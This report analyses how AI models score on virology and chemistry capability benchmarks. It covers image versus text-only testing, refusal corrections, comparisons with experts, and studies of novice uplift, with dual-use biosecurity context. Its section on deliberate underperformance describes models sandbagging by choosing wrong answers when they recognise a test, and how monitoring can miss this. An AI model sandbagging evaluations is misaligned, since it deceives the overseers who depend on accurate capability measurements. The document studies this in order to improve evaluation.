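The human scores on the VCT are even less comparable. The 22.1% and the 21.1% come from different versions of the test as well as different mixes of questions. Meta's report prints a human score of 22.0% beside its models' text-only scores without stating which questions the humans answered. It is probably the full-set average, rounded. If so, the mismatch would be harmless if experts find questions with and without images equally hard, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether they do.

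### The experiment that would settle it

To measure what images add, testers would have to give a model the same questions with the image, without it, and with a written description in its place, keeping everything else the same. The invented scores below show how comparing the results could separate explanations that a single VCT score mixes together.

| Picture removed | Description instead | Picture shown | Likely explanation |
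|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 50% | The text nearly gives the answer away |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | The picture matters, and the model reads it well |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | The model knows what to do but sees badly |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | The model struggles even when it knows what the picture shows |

The result would depend heavily on who wrote the descriptions. A virologist would pick out the feature that matters and might name it with a technical term, so the model would not have to find the feature and would have less to interpret. A novice might describe the colour of the liquid and overlook the cells. It would be best to use descriptions from both, written by people who have not seen the answer. The difference between the two scores would then show how much a text-only model depends on a user who already knows what to look for, which is close to what a risk assessor wants to know about novices.

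If a question in the picture-free version of the test refers to "the image below", a model may decline to answer or invent something to describe. Testers would have to tell the model in the instructions that the picture is missing and ask for its best answer anyway.

The experiment would be easy to run on models. SecureBio already has the questions and pictures, so most of the work would be writing descriptions for the 172 picture questions in VCT-V2. The sample is just large enough to be useful. If removing the pictures turned 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the pictures would be worth 11.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. An effect of 3 or 4 points would probably be too small to distinguish from chance. Testing human experts would be harder, because a person who has seen a question once can't answer it afresh. Researchers would have to divide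 the experts into groups and give each group a different form of each question.

Medical imaging offers a partial example. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested a range of models on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays, including some models that did not receive the images. One of these, a medical model called MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3%. The best model that received the images scored 68.8%, but two others that received them scored below 48%, so a model with the images can still do worse than one without them.

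Guessing helps more here than on the VCT, since most of the questions ask whether a particular finding is present. The comparison is also between different models, which may differ in medical knowledge as well as in their ability to interpret images. Another check in the study avoids that problem. The researchers replaced the image with one carrying the opposite label, which presumably means an X-ray that calls for the opposite answer, and looked at whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the model was not relying on the image. The same check could work for some VCT questions if a virologist could find a picture of the experiment going wrong in another way.

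### Reading figures from papers

Researchers can also test more directly how well models read images. FigQA, part of the LAB-Bench suite of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA, asks multiple-choice questions about scientific figures. A model that did badly on FigQA would be unlikely to do well on VCT questions that depend on their images.

Epoch AI judged LAB-Bench as a whole to be largely saturated by June 2025, but some parts may not be. In Meta's tests, all four open models scored below the human experts on protocols and DNA sequences, and overtook them only on questions about the scientific literature. Meta excluded tasks with images, so its results provide no evidence about FigQA.

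In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, an expert showed the model two figures from an unpublished study. The model interpreted both correctly and explained why they mattered, more completely than GPT-5.4 did with the same material. The figures were unlikely to be in its training data. But two figures are a very small sample, and because the model also had background on the study, it may have inferred part of the result from that.

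Skill at reading published figures may not carry over to photographs of failed experiments. Scientists make a result easy to see in a figure by cropping the picture, labelling the samples and choosing a clear example. A photograph from the bench may be blurred or badly lit, and nobody has marked the part that matters, so the model must first notice that something is odd. A high score on FigQA, which tests models on published figures, therefore does not show whether a model would spot a problem in a bench photograph.

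### What a text-only result leaves out

Meta used only the text questions from the first version of the VCT, which left out 69% of the test. Reflection did the same with VCT-V2, leaving out 62%, and warns that its results do not represent performance on the complete test.

Leaving out images matters more if the model accepts them, because a text-only test then gives the developer no evidence about how well the model would respond to a novice's photograph. A table comparing several models can hide this gap when every model takes only the text questions, because a model's skill at interpreting images doesn't affect its score.

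If a model does not accept images, its text-only score is a fair measure of what it can do with written problems but provides little evidence about the picture questions. Suppose a model gets Beam's 52% on the 107 text-only questions and fails all 172 picture questions. It would have about 56 right answers out of 279, or 20%. It would score more than twice as high as the experts on the text-only subset, but slightly below the first version's expert reference score on the full set. The 20% figure is probably too low, since the model might answer some picture questions from the text alone.

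It also underestimates what users could do. Someone with a text-only model could describe the picture in words, or paste in a description from a second model that accepts images. A developer could test the second method by having an image-reading model describe all 172 pictures, then giving the text-only model all of VCT-V2 with the descriptions in place of the pictures.

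## Are there comparable tests for chemistry?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and the *Beam Model Technical Report* both assess chemical weapons risk, but neither describes a chemical counterpart to the VCT. Other developers or government institutes may have built one and kept it private.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons, but all five evaluations it reports for them are biological. The three for CB-1 are long virology planning tasks, the VCT, and a test of designing DNA that evades screening by synthesis companies. The two for CB-2 are exercises with biological sequences. The system card also lists an organic chemistry test, but under the model's general scientific capabilities rather than in the weapons assessment.

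Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5. As with earlier models, it monitors use for chemical risks and runs classifiers, separate programs that screen messages between the user and the model. The classifiers block high-priority chemical weapons content that is not dual-use, meaning it has little or no legitimate purpose, so a question that a factory chemist might also ask would presumably get through. These safeguards can reduce the risk even if nobody has measured the model's chemical ability, but they don't show how much the model could help someone who got past them.

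Reflection tested chemistry with WMDP's 408 text-only chemistry questions. The models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. The questions range from general chemistry to procurement and deployment, so they touch on more of the steps towards an attack than the VCT does.

Reflection measured how likely each model was to continue the question with A, B, C or D, and counted the most likely letter as its answer. This method prevents refusals, which is an advantage. However, models also cannot reason before they answer, which probably lowers the scores of those that do best with lengthy reasoning, so low scores are weak evidence that a model is not dangerous.

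For biology, Reflection ran four knowledge tests, two tasks for AI agents, a refusal test and a trial with 20 people. WMDP is the only test in its chemical weapons section, although Reflection also drew on an outside evaluation when it rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited".

### Chemistry tests that use pictures

Researchers have built image-based chemistry tests for another purpose, to learn how well models reason about chemistry and whether they could assist chemists. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early one, MaCBench, which has 1,155 questions, each with an image. Some questions ask the model to extract data from a table or graph, some show a laboratory scene, and others show measurements to interpret.

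The researchers tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the models recognised laboratory equipment 77% of the time but correctly compared the hazards of two laboratory set-ups only 46% of the time. They also struggled with tasks that took several steps. They found the tallest peak in a graph of X-ray measurements 74% of the time, but put the three tallest in order only 28% of the time. When the same measurements came as text, all four models found the tallest peak every time.

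Because the models were better at naming laboratory equipment than at judging hazards, Alampara and colleagues infer that they could not bridge the gaps in tacit knowledge often discussed in biosafety. The evidence does not fully support this inference, because judging whether a bench is safe is a different skill from knowing why a synthesis failed.

Two tests from 2026 cover newer models. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with several linked parts, based on chemistry competitions, textbooks and research papers. A model earns partial credit for each correct step. The paper does not state how many problems the test contains, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

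Every image in ChemArgus has a matching description, which the researchers wrote to capture what a competent reader would see. The same model can therefore take the same problems either way, a comparison that nobody has published for the VCT. In a third condition, a model could call on a separate AI image reader. The scores below are for solving a whole problem in one go:

| Model | Images | Researchers' descriptions | AI image reader |
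|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 46.5% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8% | 33.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3% | 36.0% | 27.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 32.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3% | 26.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | 23.5% | 52.0% |

Seven models took the problems both with images and with written descriptions. Four of them, including Opus 5, the best model overall, scored 6.5 to 7.7 points higher with descriptions. The other three scored at most 2 points higher with images. However, people who understood the chemistry wrote the descriptions, and a novice's would probably help less.

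The image reader lowered the scores of five models and more than doubled GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 may have been good at querying the image reader for the information it needed, but its 28.5-point gain appears to come from a single run and should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Models also lost points by failing to work through long solutions correctly. All of them scored higher when given the correct answer to each preceding part of a problem. On problems with images, this help raised Opus 5's score from 53.8% to 64.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 23.2% to 30.4%.

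The ranking is less certain for two reasons. Opus 5 ran in different software from the other models, which may have affected its lead. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers that needed judgement, including its own, although its low scores give no sign that it graded its own answers more generously.

### The closest relative of the VCT

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the VCT's design. Its 756 questions are based on real laboratory records, with 664 on organic synthesis and 92 on materials science. The images include photographs of experiments, instrument screens and microscope pictures. Twenty-two contributors with laboratory experience wrote the questions, and two other experts reviewed each one. A typical question asks about the state of an experiment, the probable cause of a problem or the next step.

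Models answer in their own words and receive between 0 and 3 points per question. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also took the test, marked the answers. Two human experts re-marked about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and their average score in each subject area differed from the original by less than 1.5 percentage points. This supports the averages, but large errors in marking individual answers could still have cancelled out.

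The eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Opus 4.7 scoring highest. They did worst on questions about the work that follows a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, averaging 34.9%. Li and colleagues had more material on this work, so questions about it make up more than half the test and lower the overall score.

Five undergraduates and five people at PhD level answered 100 of the synthesis questions. The undergraduates averaged 31.0% and the PhD group 45.9%. Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. For CB-1, the undergraduates may be the more important comparison, because a model can be worse than a PhD chemist and still answer more questions correctly than its user could. But five undergraduates are too few to establish how large that advantage is.

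The researchers also gave the models the wrong images for these 100 questions. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, and every model lost at least 12.9 points, so the models were clearly using the images. But the drop does not measure how much the right image helps, because a wrong image can mislead a model that would have done better with none.

Experts sorted the errors in the three best models' answers that fell short of full marks. Misread evidence accounted for 40.0% of the errors, and another 35.8% were conclusions or advice that did not fit the state of the experiment. In one case, similar to the pupil's felt-tip pen experiment, a chemist had used a solvent to separate the substances in a sample on a coated plate. The result was poor because the solvent was unsuitable. The model instead gave too large a sample as the cause and described the spots as badly applied, although the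 chemist had applied them normally.

### Why these are not risk scores

A high score on any of these tests would show that a model is good at some kinds of chemistry. To treat the score as a sign of danger, an assessor would also need to know that would-be attackers lack those skills, and none of the three tests was designed to establish that. Many MaCBench questions concern crystal structures or data tables, and its largest group has 308 questions about reading tables of material compositions.

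The tests also lack some of the features that make the VCT relevant to uplift. SecureBio checked that non-experts could not find the VCT's answers online, whereas Li and colleagues checked that each of their questions was sound and answerable.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues used AI models to test candidate problems and kept those that were challenging enough, which is sensible for a test meant to leave room for improvement. But a model that fails these problems may still be able to help a novice with easier work that the novice couldn't do alone.

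Chemical weapons work also has different bottlenecks from virology. A virus can multiply and spread between people, so success with a small amount in the laboratory could matter a great deal. Chemicals do not, so the harm depends much more on how much an attacker has and how it reaches people. Obtaining materials, working safely at a larger scale and releasing the product may therefore be greater obstacles than any single experiment. Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve agent but, according to Manheim, did not release it effectively.

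A bench test can miss problems that come with larger scale. For example, a cook who makes good jam in a saucepan may burn a hundred-litre batch because heat moves differently through a large pot. Practice with a saucepan, or advice based on photographs of one, would not necessarily prevent this.

### What a chemical VCT would need

To design a comparable test for chemistry, specialists would first need to work out which steps toward a chemical attack stop people with basic scientific training, and whether a model's advice could get them past those steps. If the main barrier is access to materials, even an excellent troubleshooting test would not measure whether a model helps people overcome it.

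If laboratory skill turns out to be a barrier, LabOPBench shows that a suitable test is feasible. Chemists could write questions about failures in their own harmless work, using unpublished photographs and leaving out anything specific to weapons. Testers would then filter the questions as SecureBio did for the VCT, and would need many more than ten people to set the human scores. Written descriptions of the images, like those in ChemArgus but some of them by novices, would show whether a model's ability to interpret images matters. Developers would also need to test a helpful-only version of the model.

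Pictures would be less useful for the steps outside the laboratory. Realistic questions about procurement or release could also be dangerous to circulate, even among testers. Government specialists may be better able to assess those steps in private, and a developer could publish the overall finding without the questions.

### Can a biology score stand in for chemistry?

Developers that use a combined "chemical and biological" category might argue that a model's abilities in chemistry and biology tend to rise together. This is partly supported by the fact that many troubleshooting skills are general, such as noticing what is odd and working out which explanation fits. GLM-5.2 had the best score on the text-only subset of VCT-V2 and the second-best on WMDP's chemistry questions.

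Other results show that a model can do well on biology tests without doing well on chemistry tests. Beam came first of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and tied for third on the VCT-V2 subset, but it finished less than four points above the lowest score on WMDP's chemistry questions. The way Reflection ran the chemistry questions may explain some of this difference. Results also vary between chemistry tests, since GLM-5.2 had the lowest score of any model on ChemArgus when it worked from the researchers' descriptions.

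The tests also differ in how the model compares with people. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as expert virologists on the VCT, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly below the PhD group on LabOPBench. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate the lead on the VCT, but the model would probably still lead without it. The PhD group was very small, so the chemistry result could easily change with more participants. Still, on current evidence, GPT-5.5 is probably not as far ahead of chemists as it is of virologists.

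A high biology score is still a reasonable ground for precautions in both fields. If a developer adds chemical safeguards because of a model's high virology score, and the model turns out not to be dangerous in chemistry, the main harm is that the safeguards block some requests unnecessarily. A low biology score is a much weaker reason to omit chemical safeguards, because the model might be better at chemistry.

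This matters most for the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic concluded Opus 5 does not cross. It covers novel chemical weapons, but the evidence came from biological sequence tests and from trials in which Opus 5 did worse than an earlier model, Mythos 5, at running a protein-design project. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work, which would probably hamper a chemistry project too. That gives some indirect reassurance about chemical weapons, but much less than a test of chemical design would.

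## How do current models score against human experts?

In February 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, which SecureBio later found to be the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the VCT. Models that reason at length before answering did not arrive until that autumn, so a model could beat the median expert without such reasoning. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, against the experts' average of 22.1%, and SecureBio found that it beat every expert who had taken the test.

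The table gives published scores on the test with its images. The dates are model release dates, except for GPT-5.5, which is listed by the date of SecureBio's test. Anthropic changed how it runs the VCT in 2026, so two of its models have two scores.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Measured by | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | not given | SecureBio | First to beat the median expert |
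| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio | 75th percentile of experts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | SecureBio | 81st percentile |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | SecureBio | Beat 94% of experts |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio | Beat every expert |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% | Anthropic | Older set-up |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% / 59% | Anthropic | Older / updated set-up |
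| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio | Beat every expert |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 45% | Anthropic | Older set-up |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% / 55% | Anthropic | Older / updated set-up |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI | Few details of the test conditions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic | Updated set-up |

The table ends on 1 September 2026, so it does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

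SecureBio's rows are the most reliable evidence of the trend, because one organisation produced them all. The best score rose by about 10 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, which came out roughly six months apart, but by only about 8 points over the following year. Progress in practical virology may have slowed, or mistakes in the official answers may be holding scores down. Models were still improving at specialist biology, as GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on World-Class Biology showed.

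### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

The test set-up can change which model scores higher. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it updated its VCT software to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 3 points under the old set-up but trailed it by 4 under the new one.

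The two models' average barely changed, from 57.5% to 57%, which fits Anthropic's view that the two set-ups are equivalent overall. But the models' order reversed, and chance is an unlikely explanation because SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.5 suggest that a single run typically differs from the average by only about a point. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, which is reasonable because all these scores are more than double the expert average. However, gaps of a few points are too small to rank the models reliably, especially between rows from different organisations.

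The organisations also differ in how they choose which version of a model to report. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported the best result from several snapshots (copies saved during training) and a helpful-only version. Reporting the best result slightly favours lucky runs. If four snapshots were equally good and each score varied by about one point, the best of the four would be about one point too high on average.

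A bigger concern is that the top-scoring version may not be the one people can use. Using its score is acceptable for estimating the most a model can do, but that score is a poor match for SecureBio's, which come from particular pre-release versions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several scores on its CB-1 tests from an earlier helpful-only snapshot and did not specify whether the VCT score was one of them.

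Even a single organisation's scores for a model can differ. In SecureBio's testing, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology. SecureBio later gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, and its comparison of the two models implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 before release, or SecureBio may have changed the test conditions.

The tests may also have differed in the tools the models could use. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent, and the 54% is the score without Codex. SecureBio also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model it had previously tested on the VCT, although Anthropic had published a higher score for Mythos 5 earlier that month. These claims can both be true, because SecureBio may not have tested Mythos 5, or Mythos 5 may have scored lower under SecureBio's conditions.

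The highest score in the table, 67.4% for Grok 4.6, is the hardest to interpret. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports this score and 65.5% for Grok 4.5, both at high reasoning effort and without production safeguards. It does not give the test version, answer format, tools or number of runs. SpaceXAI ran another biology test with tools switched on, but does not say whether it did the same for the VCT.

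Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain Grok 4.6's lead. The gap between Grok 4.6 and Opus 5's older score is 8.4 points, and the margin of error on that gap would be about 7.4 points if SpaceXAI and Anthropic had used the same scoring on separate sets of 322 questions. Grok 4.6 may really be better at virology troubleshooting. It may also have had web search, an easier answer format or some exposure to the questions in training. An independent run by SecureBio would help to separate these explanations. It would also be informative about the test, because a genuine 67% would mean that a model can work out at least two-thirds of the official answers.

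SpaceXAI also reports 47.8% for Grok 4.6 on "Biosecurity VCT", an internal companion test that mixes questions a model should answer with questions it should refuse. Its scores don't belong in the same series as scores on the VCT itself.

### Refusals

The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, so its score of 52.0% needs no correction for refusals. Refusals matter more on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers riskier subjects. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 64.7%, but both other models scored higher when the questions they refused were excluded.

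That ranking may be wrong, because a model can lose points by refusing questions it could answer. On a cookery test with 65 questions on baking and 35 on deep-frying, two models with the same knowledge could score differently if one refused every frying question because hot oil is dangerous.

| | Baking (65 questions) | Frying (35 questions) | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers everything | 52 right | 14 right | 66% | 66% |
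| Model that refuses frying questions | 52 right | refuses all | 52% | 80% |

The refusing model's raw score is 14 points lower than the other model's and its corrected score is 14 points higher, although the two models are equally knowledgeable. The corrected score is too high because frying is the harder subject for both models. If frying had been easier than baking, the corrected score would have been too low. It would be fairer to compare the models only on the questions both answered, which would give each a score of 80%.

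Even without knowing anything about the refused questions, a reader can tell that if the model had answered them, its score would have been between its raw score and its raw score plus the share it refused. For the refusing cookery model, that range is 52% to 87%.

The limits are too wide to be useful when a model refuses nearly everything. If a model refuses 91 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 9 right, its corrected score is 78%, but its score if it had answered every question could be anything from 7% to 98%. Opus 4's corrected score on the HPCT has this problem, so it is almost no evidence that Opus 4 knew more than GPT-5.5.

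How refusals are counted also changes the ranking of real models on World-Class Biology. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had corrected scores of 56.2% and 57.2%, ahead of the GPT-5.5 version at 53.2%. But they refused about 16% of the questions, while the GPT-5.5 version refused 4.9%. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to about 47% and 48%, behind the GPT-5.5 version.

Refusals can be hard to identify. In ABLE, SecureBio's test of whether AI agents can use protein-design software, the GPT-5.5 agent often declined a task, proposed a safer alternative and then solved part of the original task. On the planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes any run with such a statement, which leaves no runs to score on that task. Counting every refusal as zero would also be misleading, because a user could have used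 the partial answer.

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by removing the safeguards, which come in two layers. Filters outside the model block certain messages, and training teaches the model itself to decline. OpenAI switched off the biological filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the trained refusals remained. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, its term for a helpful-only model, with neither layer. On a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, the planned release version refused, while the railfree version set a new record.

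Tests of a helpful-only version can still understate a model's knowledge. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic doubts this significantly affected its conclusions.

### Deliberate underperformance

A refusal is usually visible in the record of a test, but deliberate wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging, look like ignorance. A model might learn to sandbag if training discouraged it from being useful on dangerous subjects, or if it recognised a test and expected a high score to bring restrictions. Exact-match scoring makes sandbagging easy because a single wrong letter loses the question.

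Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked the model for sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded test transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered these. A researcher then reviewed the flagged cases in a random sample of transcripts. Anthropic also examined cases where scores had fallen sharply from earlier to later checkpoints, since the model may have been hiding biological knowledge it had shown before. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but acknowledged that its checks could easily miss a subtle form that the model never put into words.

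Each check has an obvious gap. If a model selects B and D instead of B and C without comment, a grader sees nothing suspicious. Comparing checkpoints works only if an earlier one answered honestly. Reporting the highest score across snapshots, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, gives some protection, but also only if at least one snapshot performed at its full ability.

Anthropic reports that automated monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging, but this was general monitoring rather than a dedicated check of the VCT runs. Anthropic also saw elevated "evaluation awareness" (signs that the model recognised when it was being tested), though less than in some other recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related warning sign, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how the model will be graded. Checking for this works only when the model writes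 such thoughts down.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can only lower a model's score, so Opus 5's 59% is no less alarming if the model was sandbagging. The danger is that a developer might mistake a low score for evidence of safety.

### What "outperforms experts" means

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert on that expert's own questions, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol later did the same. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% overall, the highest score SecureBio had recorded up to then, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score must have been lower. A percentile can't rise above 100, so comparing these models with individual experts no longer shows which is best.

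The test was scored strictly, and the experts had to answer without looking at the cells again or testing a possible fix. Their average of 22% therefore does not show how often virologists solve problems in their own laboratories.

A model can beat the experts and still be unreliable. Opus 5 scored 59%, so it chose the wrong set of statements on about two questions in five.

Expertise also includes judgement that the VCT doesn't test. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found the model's reasoning impressively nuanced, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. But it sometimes misread papers, and it repeated its false conclusions under further questioning until someone pointed out the error.

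Mythos 5.1 scored 2.6 times the expert average on the VCT, but specialists' ratings of it were less impressive. In Anthropic's red-teaming sessions, biology experts gave a helpful-only version a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, while a 3 means that using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

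The two results are compatible because the red-teamers used the model to develop whole attack scenarios, which is a very different task from answering single troubleshooting questions. Reviewers found the model was too optimistic about practical obstacles, made scaling errors by a factor of ten or more, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the final model.

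The ratings are a rough measure too, because experts can disagree widely about the same model. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0, meaning it offers nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search.

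## Does a high score mean that the model would help a novice?

In two studies published in February 2026, novices used AI models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models made novices several times better at answering hard biology questions, but did not measurably increase the number who completed the core tasks in a laboratory. A high VCT score is therefore good evidence that a model can help a novice with written problems, but much weaker evidence that it can help with physical work.

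### Novices at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the desk study, which covered eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, each alternating between using AI models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on long computer-based tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

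Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so this ratio overstates the gain in accuracy. Accuracy was roughly 3.4 times as high with models, at just over 17% compared with about 5%.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. Part of this difference arises because SecureBio had removed questions that non-experts could answer with web search, so the internet-only group was almost certain to score low. On an unfiltered sample of laboratory problems, the same models would presumably give novices a smaller advantage.

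The assisted novices also scored higher than the experts, who averaged 22.2%, but that lead could easily be due to chance. The study used 60 VCT questions, and two participants answered each one. If half of the answers came from people with models, the margin of error on the assisted novices' 27.7% is about 11 points, twice their lead. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

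Models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On the VCT, o3 alone scores 43.8% on the full set. For a rough estimate of how many correct answers the novices failed to use, suppose the models they consulted would have answered 40% of the questions correctly, and the novices could answer 5% of the rest themselves. To score 27.7%, the novices would have had to keep about 62% of the models' correct answers and either reject the others or make them wrong, which takes only one changed letter under exact-match scoring.

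Models gave no measurable benefit in one long virology exercise, where people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Perhaps much of a model's help is in finding the right information, which matters less to someone who already has it.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an eight-week laboratory trial held in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

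Participants received safety training but no training in laboratory technique. They were given goals without instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three.

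| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

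Every interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The clearest sign of a benefit is in the task of growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers did not adjust for having made several comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive.

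People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and 21 of these were each reached by a larger share of people with models than of people without them. This could matter for a real attacker, who might continue for longer than eight weeks.

After seeing the results, the researchers analyzed the five tasks together and estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. A fivefold gain like the one on the VCT is unlikely.

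Too few people succeeded for the trial to produce a more precise result. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the models gave no help.

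Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers, warns in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded. But five of the nine who succeeded had no AI model, so their success is a reason to worry about biology in general more than about AI.

The chance to learn from failure may also explain some of the gap between the two studies. In the laboratory study, a person with only the internet could change one thing, try again and see whether it worked. The desk study offered no such feedback, so a novice who could not find the answer online had little else to try.

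### How much did images help?

The novices in the trial asked for help with images less often than one might expect from the VCT's design. Those with access to models sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image.

The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all AI use in the trial, so some participants who appear never to have uploaded an image may have sent one to Claude.

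People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this link. An increase of one standard deviation in uploads was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. Growing cells is a sensible task to examine because people judge the health of cells partly by their appearance, whereas images would matter less for choosing DNA sequences.

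Images may still help novices despite this result. Novices may photograph their cells mainly when something looks wrong. If so, those in the most trouble would have uploaded the most images, which could hide a real benefit. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning which participants may upload images.

The same problem affects the finding that people who used the models more did no better. Heavy users had 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible.

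Participants in both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any single AI model. This comparison may slightly understate how helpful the models were, because people could divide their praise among several of them. Still, a video can show a novice how a skilled person moves, including how to hold a tool and how quickly to work. The VCT does not measure this kind of help, because the model is given an image of an experiment and responds in words. A model could therefore be excellent at interpreting photographs and still be a poor substitute for a demonstration.

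Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people using the models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that the models would have helped.

### From a failed experiment to a successful one

To benefit from a model's troubleshooting ability, a novice must notice a problem, photograph it, ask about it well, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right advice by hand. They could fail at any of these steps.

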